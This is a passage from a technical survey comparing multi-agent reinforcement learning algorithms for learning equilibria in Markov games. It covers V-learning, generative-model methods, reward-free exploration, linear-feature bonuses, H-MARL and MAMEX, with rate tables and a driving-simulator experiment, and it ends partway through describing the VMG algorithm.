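The published rates use different units. Liu and colleagues, Song and colleagues and *V-Learning* count episodes, whereas Chen and colleagues count single transitions, and an episode contains $H$ transitions. For example, the joint model needs $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and one method that uses a simulator needs $H^4S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. These bounds differ by a factor of $HS$, not $S$. All rates below are in episodes, with simulator transitions divided by $H$. The numerical examples assume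 $H=5$, $S=10$, three actions per player and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignore constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

### Many players

Two players with three actions each have nine joint actions, and ten such players have 59,049. A joint model needs data on all of them. V-learning avoids this because it never estimates the value of a joint action. Each player runs its own copy of the algorithm and observes only the state, its own action and its own reward.

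For every step and state, a player keeps a visit count, an upper value and a probability distribution over its own actions. Suppose that the $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$ brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. The player then updates

$$\widetilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\widetilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\bigl(r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\bigr),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

and sets the upper value $\overline V_h(s)$ to $\widetilde V_h(s)$ or $H-h+1$, whichever is smaller. These weights favor recent visits. With $H=5$, the hundredth visit has a weight of 5.7%, compared with 1% in a plain average. Old visits deserve less weight because the upper values at the next step were still close to their cap at that time.

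The player also passes the total $r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')$ to a no-regret method, which updates the player's action probabilities. The player learns the payoff of only the action it took, and the payoffs drift as the other players change their behavior. Methods for *adversarial bandits* can handle both difficulties, and V-learning uses one of them, a form of follow-the-regularized-leader.

The no-regret method replaces the equilibrium computation that makes the upper values of Multi-Nash-VI cover every deviation. In V-learning, the upper value is a weighted average of what the player's own past actions earned, plus bonuses. A fixed action might have earned more against the same behavior of the others, but the excess is at most the method's regret. A bonus that covers this regret, as well as the randomness of the transitions, therefore makes the upper value large enough. For a CCE, it is

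$$\beta_t=c\sqrt{\frac{H^3A_i\,\iota}{t}} .$$

The count $t$ is the number of visits to the state, regardless of the actions the players took there, and the bonus depends only on the player's own number of actions.

In a CE, a player also cannot gain by replacing one particular action with another. The player therefore needs a method with low *swap regret*, which is the most it could have gained in hindsight by choosing a replacement for each of its actions. The bound on swap regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{A_i}$, so the bonus becomes $cA_i\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$.

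A rough calculation gives the rates if visits at each step are spread evenly, so that every state has $K/S$ visits after $K$ episodes. For a CCE, the bonuses over $H$ steps add up to about $H\sqrt{H^3SA_{\max}\iota/K}$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $H^5SA_{\max}\iota/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and the larger bonus for a CE gives $H^5SA_{\max}^2\iota/\varepsilon^2$. *V-Learning* proves these rates in its Theorems 6 and 7. The number of players appears only in the logarithm $\iota$.

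| Method | Episodes | 2 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, CE or CCE | $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 5.6 × 10⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
| V-learning, CE | $H^5SA_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁷ |
| V-learning, CCE | $H^5SA_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ | 9.4 × 10⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁶ |

Other versions of V-learning have slightly different rates. Song and colleagues prove the same rate for a CCE, but their rate for a CE scales with $H^6$, which they attribute to a different method for controlling swap regret. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, Mao and Başar prove a rate for a CCE that scales with $H^6$.

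*On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) matches the rates in the table with a simpler algorithm. (The introduction gives $A_{\max}^2$ for a CCE as well, but Theorem 1 proves $A_{\max}$.) Each player divides its visits to a state into stages. The first stage has $H$ visits, and each later stage is about $1+1/H$ times as long as the one before, so for $H=5$ the lengths are 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and so on. The player updates its upper value only at the end of a stage, using only that stage's visits. These visits have equal weight, so a standard bandit method is enough.

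By these rates, V-learning needs fewer episodes even with two players, unless the horizon is long. For a CE, the joint model's bound is $S\prod_iA_i/(HA_{\max}^2)$ times V-learning's. With two players who have equally many actions, this ratio is $S/H$, so the joint model needs fewer episodes only if the horizon is longer than the number of states.

However, constants can reverse this order. The V-learning algorithm of Mao and colleagues for CCE has a bonus of $6\sqrt{H^2A_i\iota/n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits in the latest stage. With $\iota=20$, this bonus falls to 1 once a stage has 54,000 visits, which takes about 324,000 visits to the state. The sum form of the joint model's bonus falls to 1 after 337 visits to each joint action. If the players try all joint actions equally often, this takes about 3,000 visits to the state with two players and 20 million with ten. By this measure,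 the joint model needs fewer visits than V-learning with up to six players, and more with seven or more.

In the worst case, no method for learning Nash equilibria can avoid growth that is exponential in the number of players. Song and colleagues cite a lower bound that establishes this even for one-step games in which each player has two actions and the learner observes payoffs without noise. The joint model's growth with the number of joint actions is therefore a weakness only when the goal is a CE or a CCE.

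One disadvantage of V-learning is that its bounds contain an extra factor of $H$ compared with the joint model, and of $H^2$ compared with the best known lower bound. *V-Learning* traces one of the two factors of $H$ in the gap to the lower bound to the weights $\alpha_t$, and suggests that regret bounds based on variances might remove the other.

The result is a mixture of past policies instead of a single Markov policy, so the players have to keep a record of their learning history. This record takes up to $HSK\sum_iA_i$ numbers, which grows only linearly with the number of players but also grows with the number of episodes. After the 9.4 million episodes in the table, ten players would have to store about 14 billion numbers. A complete table of joint-action probabilities for ten players has only three million entries, and with up to 18 players it is still smaller than the record.

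If the game has many players and the output must be a single Markov policy, *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* provides an algorithm with a bound of $H^6S^2A_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a CE. In the example, this is at most 1.4 billion episodes, 50 times as many as V-learning needs but far fewer than the joint model needs with ten players.

V-learning as published doesn't keep lower values either, so the players cannot compute a certificate or stop early when it is small enough. They have to rely on the theoretical number of episodes or measure the deviation gap another way. The players may also play badly while they learn. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) note in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that the learning phase of V-learning has no regret guarantee. Only the mixture constructed afterwards is an approximate equilibrium.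 Multi-Nash-VI bounds the sum of the deviation gaps during learning, which matters if the practice episodes have real consequences.

V-learning needs much less computation than Multi-Nash-VI. It performs a constant number of operations and one call to the bandit method for each new observation, whereas Multi-Nash-VI must solve linear programs whose size grows with the number of joint actions.

Players sometimes observe more than their own rewards. In the aggregative games of Mu and colleagues, a player's immediate reward depends on its own action and on a summary of the others' actions, such as total electricity demand. A player who sees the summary can work out the immediate reward each of its actions would have earned. It still observes the next state only for the action it took, because the summary need not determine the transitions. The new algorithm uses this information both to evaluate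 actions and to predict their next rewards. Good predictions tighten the regret bound, but the worst-case rates remain $SA_{\max}T^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a CCE and $SA_{\max}^2T^5/\varepsilon^2$ for a CE, where $T$ is the horizon. These are the rates of ordinary V-learning, so any advantage is limited to favorable games, such as the smart-grid game in the previous section.

### A simulator that can start from any state

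Some simulators let a learner choose any step, state and joint action and get back a random next state, without playing an episode from the start. Theorists call such a simulator a *generative model*. It removes the need for exploration, because the learner can collect data on rare states directly.

The *plug-in method* is the simplest way to use such a simulator. The learner draws the same number $N$ of next states for every step, state and joint action, and computes the observed frequencies. It then finds an equilibrium of the learned game as if those frequencies were exact, without adding bonuses. The method does not need optimism because deviations have as much data as recommended actions, so a profitable deviation cannot be missed for lack of data.

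Chen and colleagues guarantee that, for Nash equilibria and CCEs, $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per combination are enough when $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt H$, up to a constant and a logarithm. There are $HS\prod_iA_i$ combinations, so the total is $H^4S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, or $H^3S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the two-player example, the learner draws 12,500 samples for each of 450 combinations, which is 5.6 million transitions, or 1.1 million episodes. The guarantee is stronger than that of Multi-Nash-VI because it bounds the deviation gap from every starting state.

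Chen and colleagues do not treat CEs here, but a short argument gives a slightly weaker bound for them. Let $\pi$ be a CE of the learned game, computed backwards from the last step, and let $\hat D^{\pi}$ be the best-deviation value in that game. For each joint action, the difference from the true value is

$$\hat D^{\pi}_h-D^{\pi}_h=\hat P_h\bigl(\hat D^{\pi}_{h+1}-D^{\pi}_{h+1}\bigr)+(\hat P_h-P_h)D^{\pi}_{h+1}.$$

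The function $D^{\pi}_{h+1}$ depends on the policy for later steps, which the learner computed only from samples for those steps. The simulator drew the samples for step $h$ independently of them, so we can treat the function as fixed when analyzing step $h$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound of order $H\sqrt{\iota/N}$ on the last term, without $\sqrt S$. The same holds for the value of obeying $\pi$. Over $H$ steps the errors add up to order $H^2\sqrt{\iota/N}$, so $N$ has to be about $H^4\iota/\varepsilon^2$. The total is $H^4S\prod_iA_i\,\iota/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $H$ more than for a CCE. A bound that uses variances would probably remove that factor.

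Multi-Nash-VI and the plug-in method both use a learned model of a general-sum game, which can have many equilibria with very different values. The bound for Multi-Nash-VI contains $S^2$, but the plug-in bound is linear in $S$, so these features alone do not make a second factor of $S$ necessary.

In online learning, by contrast, $D^{\pi}_{h+1}$ depends on $\hat P_h$ through the later visit counts. The second factor of $S$ may arise because the proof handles this dependence with a bound that holds for every possible function at once. This gives a reason to expect a better bound but doesn't prove that one exists, because exploration could itself require extra samples.

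The plug-in method still needs data on every joint action. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) introduced Q-FTRL, which needs a number of samples that scales with the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product. Like V-learning, Q-FTRL combines upper values with follow-the-regularized-leader. It adapts its sampling as the players' policies change, so it can concentrate on comparing each player's actions given how the others currently play. Its bonuses use variance estimates, which gives it a better dependence on $H$ than V-learning.

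| Simulator method | Episodes | 2 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, Nash or CCE | $H^3S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁹ |
| Q-FTRL, CCE | $H^3S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 7.5 × 10⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁶ |
| Lower bound | $H^3SA_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ | 3.8 × 10⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁵ |

Q-FTRL also returns a single Markov policy, and its guarantee holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to $H$. It is therefore an attractive choice for games with many players if a simulator is available and a CCE is sufficient. Its theorem does not cover CEs in general-sum games. To find a CE with many players, the learner can still run V-learning by playing ordinary episodes in the simulator.

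The last row of the table gives a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs. Chen and colleagues prove that with fewer samples than a small constant times this number, any method has a deviation gap above $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/4 in some game. The bound applies to Nash equilibria and CCEs, and also to CEs, because every $\varepsilon$-approximate CE is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE. *V-Learning* cites a lower bound of the same order for learning from ordinary episodes.

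Q-FTRL exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sum_iA_i/A_{\max}$, which is at most the number of players, so for a fixed number of players its rate is the best possible up to constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether some method can replace the sum with the maximum and keep the same dependence on $H$. They conjecture that the lower bound is achievable, since V-learning already depends only on the maximum, though its dependence on $H$ is worse.

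A simulator may also differ from the environment in which the players will act. Robust methods account for this by using each player's worst-case value over all transition probabilities within a distance $\rho$ of the simulator's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the first algorithm for this standard model that finds a robust CCE for any $\rho$ without a factor of $\prod_iA_i$ in the number of episodes. It needs $SA_{\max}H^4D^4/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, where $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$.

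The factor of $1/\varepsilon^4$ arises because a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of an average, but not of a worst-case value. The algorithm therefore draws about $1/\varepsilon^2$ next states in each of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds of learning. An earlier method, which estimates the transitions of every joint action, needs $SH^2D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The new bound is smaller only if $\prod_iA_i/A_{\max}$ exceeds $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$. In the example with $\rho=0.5$, that threshold is 20,000, and the ratio exceeds it only with eleven or more players.

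The earlier robust method also finds CEs. When $0 < \rho \le 1/H$, its rate is $H^3S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as the plug-in method's. This supports the guess that the plug-in method can find a CE at the same rate as a CCE.

### Many reward functions

A designer may want to compare several reward functions in the same environment, such as different prices or penalties. V-learning must start again for each one, because its upper values mix rewards with transitions. A joint model keeps the transitions separate from the rewards, so the learner can reuse the model.

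However, a model learned with Multi-Nash-VI may not be suitable for other rewards. Its players stop visiting joint actions that are unattractive under the current rewards, and a new reward function can make those actions important. Multi-VI-Zero therefore explores without any rewards. In each episode it computes a measure of uncertainty backwards from the last step:

$$U_h(s,\mathbf a)=\min\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,\max_{\mathbf a'}U_{h+1}(s',\mathbf a')+\beta,\;H\Bigr\}.$$

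$U_h$ is the usual upper value with all rewards set to 0, so it includes only the bonuses. Untried joint actions keep the value $H$. In each state, the players choose the joint action with the largest $U_h$, which leads them to states with little data, including those several steps ahead. After the last episode, the learner keeps the model from the episode with the smallest $\max_{\mathbf a} U_1(s_1,\mathbf a)$.

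The learner then adds a reward function and computes an equilibrium of the learned game, again without bonuses. After about $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i\,\iota/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, every CE, CCE or Nash equilibrium of the learned game is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the same type in the true game (Theorem 16 of Liu and colleagues), and the designer can choose among them.

The theorem covers $N$ fixed reward functions using one set of episodes, and $N$ enters only through the logarithm $\iota$. All $N$ guarantees hold together with probability $1-p$ if each is allowed a failure probability of $p/N$, which adds $\ln N$ to $\iota$. If $\iota$ is 20 for one reward function, it is about 27 for a thousand, so the number of episodes increases by roughly a third. Running Multi-Nash-VI separately for each of the thousand would take a thousand times as many episodes as a single run.

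Even this small increase seems to come only from unknown rewards. The bonus with $\sqrt S$ already covers the values under any reward function, but the theorem also allows random rewards that the learner must estimate from samples, and the estimate for each reward function can fail separately. With known rewards, the same proof should work for any number of reward functions without a logarithm of $N$.

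At these rates, Multi-VI-Zero needs as many episodes to find a CE in the two-player example as two runs of V-learning. It therefore needs fewer episodes than running V-learning once per reward function when there are at least three reward functions. With ten players, that threshold would be more than 13,000.

In two-player zero-sum games, no method that explores before it knows the rewards can avoid the product of the action counts. Liu and colleagues prove that any such method needs at least a constant times $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in some games, where $A$ and $B$ are the two players' numbers of actions. With fewer episodes, its deviation gap is at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/4, even if the designer later asks about only one reward function.

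Intuitively, the rewards may turn out to make nearly all joint actions irrelevant, and the equilibrium might then depend on which of two remaining joint actions leads more often to a good state. Players who don't yet know the rewards can't tell which two will matter, so they need accurate data on all $AB$ joint actions. V-learning avoids this requirement because its players know their rewards while they explore. They need to compare their own actions only against what the other player currently does.

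The result extends to CEs and CCEs of two-player games. In a zero-sum game, the two marginal policies of an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE have a combined gap of at most $2\varepsilon$, so a method that found CCEs with much less data would do the same for Nash equilibria. Liu and colleagues do not prove a corresponding bound with the full product $\prod_iA_i$ for three or more players, although the same intuition applies. The upper bound for general-sum games also has two more factors of $H$ and one more of $S$ than their lower bound.

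## Replacing visit counts in large state spaces

Multi-Nash-VI keeps separate data for every state, so it fails when the players rarely see the same state twice. If two cars each have 100 possible positions and 100 possible speeds, the game has 100 million states. Even with the sum form of the bonus, the players would have to take a joint action about 35 million times in the same state at the same step before the data could lower that action's upper value. If positions and speeds are real numbers, the cars may never return to exactly the same state, in which case every upper value stays at $H$ and the certificate never shrinks.

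The learner must therefore generalize from similar states to new ones. Whatever replaces the visit count must still give an upper bound on the value of every deviation, including deviations into unvisited states. The errors must also add up over the steps of an episode instead of multiplying, and their total across episodes must grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

### Bonuses from features

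Xie and colleagues describe each state and joint action by $d$ known numbers, the feature vector $\phi(s,\mathbf a)$. (In this section $\phi$ no longer stands for a strategy modification.) Xie and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features:

$$r_h(s,\mathbf a)=\phi(s,\mathbf a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)=\phi(s,\mathbf a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

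The learner knows neither $\theta_h$ nor $\mu_h$. But for any function $V$, the sum $r_h+P_hV$ equals $\phi^\top w$ for some vector $w$, so the learner only has to estimate $d$ numbers per step, however many states there are. It does this by regularised least squares. If $\phi_\tau$, $r_\tau$ and $s'_\tau$ are the features, reward and next state at step $h$ of past episode $\tau$, it computes

$$\Lambda=I+\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top,\qquad \hat w=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\bigl(r_\tau+\overline V_{h+1}(s'_\tau)\bigr).$$

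The upper value of a joint action is $\phi^\top\hat w+\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, capped at $H$, where $\beta$ is now a fixed multiplier. The matrix $\Lambda$ records how much data there is in each direction of feature space. Suppose $d=2$ and all 99 visits so far had features $(1,0)$. The square root is 0.1 for any other state and joint action with these features, even if nobody has tried it. It is 1 for features $(0,1)$ and about 0.6 for $(0.8,0.6)$.

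Visit counts are the special case in which every state and joint action has its own feature. $\Lambda$ is then a diagonal matrix with entries $N+1$, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$. The extra 1 comes from the regularisation, which also pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. However, the multiplier that Xie and colleagues prove sufficient, $\beta=cdH\sqrt\iota$, is much larger than necessary in this case. With ten states and 16 joint actions, $d=160$, so the multiplier contains a factor of 160 where the bonus of Liu and colleagues has $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. Features are useful only if $d$ is much smaller than the number of states times joint actions.

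Most of the induction for the upper values survives. With high probability, $\phi^\top\hat w$ differs from $r_h+P_h\overline V_{h+1}$ by at most the bonus, at every state and joint action. If the upper values at step $h+1$ cover the best-deviation values there, then

$$\phi^\top\hat w+\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}\;\ge\;r_h+P_h\overline V_{h+1}\;\ge\;r_h+P_hD^{\pi}_{h+1}=D^{\pi}_h .$$

The equilibrium property then extends the inequality from joint actions to the state, as before.

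The error bound needs a new proof. In the tabular case, the bonus covers every function with values between 0 and $H$, which increases it by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Xie and colleagues cover only the functions that their algorithm can produce. The upper values of joint actions follow a formula with about $d^2$ parameters, so a finite grid approximates them well. The values of states are harder to cover because a small change in the payoffs can greatly change the equilibrium. The algorithm therefore rounds the payoffs to the grid before it solves the stage game. This leaves finitely many possible games and adds only $8/K$ to the certificate after $K$ episodes. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could avoid the rounding.

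The errors also add up properly. For each joint action, the difference between upper and lower value is at most the average difference at the next step plus four bonuses. Two of these come from adding and subtracting the bonus, and two from the errors of the two regressions. Over many episodes, a result from linear algebra takes the place of the pigeonhole argument:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\phi_k^\top\Lambda_k^{-1}\phi_k\le2d\ln(1+K).$$

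A visit in a new direction adds a large term, but it also increases $\Lambda$ in that direction, and there are only $d$ independent directions. For ten features and a million episodes, the square roots at one step sum to at most about 16,600, or at most about 0.017 per episode on average.

The method needs about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. It solves stage games only at states the players have visited, but the number of visited states keeps growing. Replanning from scratch in each of 10,000 ten-step episodes would require solving about 500 million stage games.

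The assumption of linear transitions is strong. Under the weaker assumption that only the values of policies are linear in the features, the regression could have an error that would remain however much data was collected. Xie and colleagues think the stronger assumption is probably essential for an efficient algorithm.

Their proof covers Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, and they leave general-sum games to future work. The induction above uses only the equilibrium property, so it should also work for a CE with one table of upper values per player. The grid would then have to cover the tables of all $m$ players. The error bound depends on the square root of the logarithm of the grid's size, so the bonus should grow no faster than $\sqrt m$. This extension is an inference from the proof, not a published theorem.

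### Planning with the most favourable dynamics

Linear features are hard to find for something like a human driver. *Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* (Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, 2022) uses a more flexible model of the environment. Its algorithm, H-MARL (hallucinated multi-agent reinforcement learning), assumes that the next state is $f(s,\mathbf a)$ plus random noise, where $f$ is unknown. A statistical model, such as a Gaussian process (which predicts from similar past cases) or a group of neural networks, provides a prediction $\mu(s,\mathbf a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,\mathbf a)$ for each coordinate of the next state. The model must be *calibrated*, meaning that with high probability, $f$ lies within $\beta\sigma$ of $\mu$ in every coordinate, for all states and joint actions.

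Each player then plans as if it could choose the dynamics inside this interval. Its upper value for a joint policy $\pi$ is

$$U_i(\pi)=\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_h r_i(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\Bigr],\qquad s_{h+1}=\mu(s_h,\mathbf a_h)+\beta\,\sigma(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\,\eta(s_h,\mathbf a_h)+\text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ picks a number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate. The players can make incompatible choices. One car may plan as if the driver behind it will brake, while another plans as if the same driver will speed up.

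The true dynamics are one of the permitted choices, so the upper value $U_i(\pi)$ is at least the true value of $\pi$ for every joint policy, including those that result from a deviation. This argument needs no induction over steps. H-MARL computes a CCE of the game in which each player chooses a whole policy and receives $U_i$. No player can gain in expectation by switching policies in this game, so each player's expected upper value is at least the expected value of any such switch in the true game. Minimizing over $\eta$ gives a lower value, and the largest expected difference between the upper and lower values over players is a certificate that bounds any player's gain from deviating. Sessa and colleagues treat only CCEs, but the same argument would work for a CE over whole policies.

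The errors, however, multiply from step to step in their analysis. Sessa and colleagues assume that the dynamics, rewards, policies and uncertainties are *Lipschitz*, which means that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a constant times as much. An error in the predicted state at one step can therefore lead to a larger error at the next. If the policies have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the proof multiplies the error at each step by

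$$1+(L_f+2\beta L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+m},$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\sigma$ are the constants of the dynamics and the uncertainty. For two players with $L_f=1$ and $L_\sigma=0$, this factor is about 2.7. It compounds to about 8,500 over ten steps, and to about $10^{65}$ over the 150 steps of their experiments. The number of episodes in the guarantee grows with the square of the compounded factor. For a fixed horizon and common types of Gaussian process, the bound shows that the average deviation gap eventually approaches zero, but it gives no useful estimate of how long this takes.

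The exponential growth may come from the proof more than from the method. In the tabular setting, an error in the transition probabilities cannot change the expected value by more than $H$, because no value exceeds $H$. Random noise could similarly limit the effect of errors. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a prediction is off by 0.1, the predicted and true distributions of the next state overlap by about 96%. The error then changes the expected value by at most about 4% of $H$, and such errors add up instead of multiplying. The proof does not use this property of the noise, which would disappear if there were little noise.

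The maximum over $\eta$ is also too hard to compute, so in practice H-MARL samples a few plausible next states at each step and keeps the one with the highest immediate reward. The result cannot exceed $U_i(\pi)$, but it can fall below the true value of a deviation. A lower value computed the same way could be too high, so the difference between the two would no longer be a valid certificate. This method also ignores states that lead to high rewards only later. To avoid this, Sessa and colleagues suggest sampling complete trajectories and keeping the best one, which requires more samples.

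### H-MARL in a driving simulator

Sessa and colleagues tested H-MARL in SMARTS, a driving simulator, with two self-driving cars and one simulated human driver. In the first scenario, one self-driving car has to merge into the other's lane. In the second, one turns right at an intersection, the other goes straight, and the human-driven car crosses. Episodes have up to 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step, a self-driving car can keep its lane, slow down, turn left or turn right. The self-driving cars' dynamics are known, but the planner has to learn how the human driver reacts, using a Gaussian process.

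The optimistic planner used $\beta=1$ and five sampled states per step. To approximate a CCE, the two cars trained with deep Q-learning inside the learned model, then chose at random among four late versions of their policies. This imitates how no-regret methods reach a CCE, but it is not guaranteed to produce one.

One comparison method planned with the mean prediction. The other used *Thompson sampling*, which draws each next state from the model's distribution instead of choosing a favourable one. The table shows averages over all learning rounds.

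| Scenario and method | Cars reaching their goal | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, mean prediction | 72.0% | 8.90 s |
| Merging, Thompson sampling | 69.9% | 8.87 s |
| Merging, H-MARL | 80.9% | 8.66 s |
| Intersection, mean prediction | 88.8% | 9.22 s |
| Intersection, Thompson sampling | 87.4% | 9.04 s |
| Intersection, H-MARL | 91.9% | 9.02 s |

H-MARL had the highest success rate in both scenarios, with a clearer lead in merging. After about 30 episodes, it performed roughly as well as a planner that knew the human driver's behaviour from the start. Model-free deep Q-learning needed several orders of magnitude more episodes to earn similar rewards.

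A separate test compared equilibrium policies with policies that each car had learned alone, with a human-driven car in place of the other self-driving car. Here the planner knew the human driver's behaviour. Over 50 merging runs, the equilibrium policies left the cars an average of 56.1 metres from their goals, compared with 57.5 metres for the separately learned policies.

These results support optimistic exploration, but Sessa and colleagues measured rewards and not deviation gaps. The cars may therefore still have had profitable deviations.

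### Weighing a model's promises against its fit

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL*, allow almost any class of models, provided that it contains the true one. In each episode, their algorithm MAMEX (multi-agent maximize-to-explore) assigns to every player $i$ and every joint policy $\pi$ the payoff

$$\widetilde U_i(\pi)=\max_f\bigl\{V^{\pi}_{f,i}-\eta L(f)\bigr\}.$$

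Here $V^{\pi}_{f,i}$ is the value of $\pi$ under model $f$, and $\eta$ is now a fixed weight, $4/\sqrt K$ for a run of $K$ episodes. The misfit $L(f)$ is the negative log-likelihood, the sum of $-\log P_f(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)$ over all observed transitions, which is large if the observed data are unlikely under the model. A high value under a model therefore counts only if the model fits the data reasonably well. This trade-off replaces the per-step bonus. MAMEX then computes an equilibrium of the game in which players choose whole policies and receive these payoffs.

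The true model $f^\star$ is one of the candidates, so $\widetilde U_i(\pi)+\eta L(f^\star)$ is at least the true value of $\pi$ for every policy $\pi$, including all deviations. The learner does not know $L(f^\star)$, but $\eta L(f^\star)$ is the same for all policies, so it doesn't affect which policies form an equilibrium.

With a single player, the algorithm can choose one model with the best balance of optimal value and fit. This does not work with several players, because a model that is favourable for one player or policy may be unfavourable for another. MAMEX therefore solves the maximization separately for each player and policy.

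The method learns quickly only if models that fit the past cannot keep overestimating the value of new policies. The *multi-agent decoupling coefficient* measures this. It is the smallest number $d_{\mathrm M}\ge1$ such that, for every player, every sequence of models $f_k$ and policies $\pi_k$, and every $\mu>0$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl(V^{\pi_k}_{f_k}-V^{\pi_k}\bigr)\;\le\;\frac1\mu\sum_{k=1}^KE_k+\mu d_{\mathrm M}+6d_{\mathrm M}H .$$

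The left-hand side is the total overestimate. $E_k$ measures how far the transition probabilities of $f_k$ are from the true ones in the situations that earlier policies lead to. If the errors $E_k$ add up to $E$, the best choice of $\mu$ gives a bound of $2\sqrt{d_{\mathrm M}E}+6d_{\mathrm M}H$. For example, if $d_{\mathrm M}=50$, $H=10$ and $E_k=1$ in each of a million episodes, the total overestimate is at most about 17,100, or 0.017 per episode.

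In the tabular case, the coefficient is polynomial in the number of states and joint actions. In *linear mixture* games, the true transition probabilities are a weighted combination of $d$ known transition models with unknown weights, and the coefficient is of order $dHR^4$, where $R$ is the highest possible total reward. The errors therefore grow polynomially with the horizon, not exponentially.

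Xiong and colleagues prove that the sum of the deviation gaps grows like $\sqrt K$ for Nash equilibria, CCEs and CEs. They also give a model-free version, which replaces $L$ with the error in the Bellman equation. In zero-sum games with linear features, its regret bound improves the factor of $d^{3/2}$ in Xie and colleagues' bound to $d$, but has a worse dependence on $H$ and an extra term for the complexity of the policy class.

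The MAMEX paper defines CE differently from Liu and colleagues. Its definition is stricter in that a player sees its whole recommended policy in advance, as in a normal-form correlated equilibrium, but weaker in that the player can replace that policy only with one that depends on just the step and the state. This restriction matters because MAMEX draws one joint policy for a whole episode, so memory could help a deviating player, as in the coin-toss example.

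Computing the equilibrium is the main practical obstacle. With three actions, ten states and five steps, a player has $3^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about $7\times10^{23}$. Xiong and colleagues assume a subroutine that can solve a game of this size. Anagnostides and colleagues show that even in a known Markov game with two steps, the task is PPAD-hard when there are many players and recommendations in different states must be independent. Their efficient algorithm for a few players does not apply directly, because it works backwards through a single Markov game, while MAMEX may evaluate each policy under a different model.

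MAMEX does not provide a certificate, but one seems possible. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, $L(f^\star)$ exceeds the smallest misfit of any model by at most $\kappa$, which depends on the complexity of the class. Adding $\eta(\min_fL(f)+\kappa)$ to $\widetilde U_i(\pi)$ then gives a valid upper value, and subtracting the same amount from the minimum over $f$ of $V^{\pi}_{f,i}+\eta L(f)$ gives a lower value. This construction is an inference from their lemma, and it would still require the difficult maximization for many policies.

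### Tilting a single model

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, object that bonuses and confidence intervals become intractable for complex models such as neural networks. Their algorithm, VMG (value-incentivized Markov game solver), uses neither. It keeps a single model and repeats four steps:

1. It computes an equilibrium $\pi_t$ of the game under the current model.
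2. It chooses a new model by solving $$f_t=\arg\min_f\Bigl\{L(f)-\alpha\sum_iV^{\dagger,\pi_{t,-i}}_{f,i}\Bigr\}.$$
3. It computes each player's best reply to the others' part of $\pi_t$ under the new model.
4. The players play one episode with $\pi_t$. They also play one episode for each player in which that player uses its best reply and the others follow $\pi_t$.

The first term in the formula favours models that fit the data, and the second favours models in which the players' best replies are worth more. Under the old model, no player could gain by deviating from $\pi_t$, so the second term picks out deviations that the old model may have undervalued, and the extra episodes then test them.

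Take the earlier example in which obeying is worth 0.5 and a deviation leads to a state worth 8 with probability 0.1. If the first 20 trials of the deviation all fail, the best-fitting estimate of this probability $q$ is 0. VMG instead minimizes

$$-20\ln(1-q)-\alpha\max(0.5,\,8q).$$

With $\alpha=10$, the solution is $q=0.75$. The deviation now looks worth 6, so the player tries it again. The learner would stop trying it only after 54 failures in a row, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

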